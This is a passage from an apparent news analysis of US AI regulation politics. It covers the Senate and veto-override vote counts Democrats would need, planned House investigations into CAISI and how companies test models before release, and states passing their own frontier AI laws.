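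She would need many of them if Trump objected. Opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 votes, so Democrats need at least four Republicans just to hold a vote. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted in June. Democrats also disagree over who should write the rules. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

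Investigations don't need the President's signature. From January, Democratic chairs can subpoena the unpublished August framework, the evidence behind the June letter, and messages between officials and companies. WilmerHale expects them to examine CAISI's independence and staffing, and how companies test models before release. The administration may resist some demands, especially for classified material, but secrecy will be harder to maintain. The bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members, also plans to investigate AI failures as they happen and help write bills.

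The states may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they won full control of six more state governments. If several of those states pass their own frontier AI laws, developers will have more to gain from a single federal standard, and the White House may have to accept some binding rules to get one.
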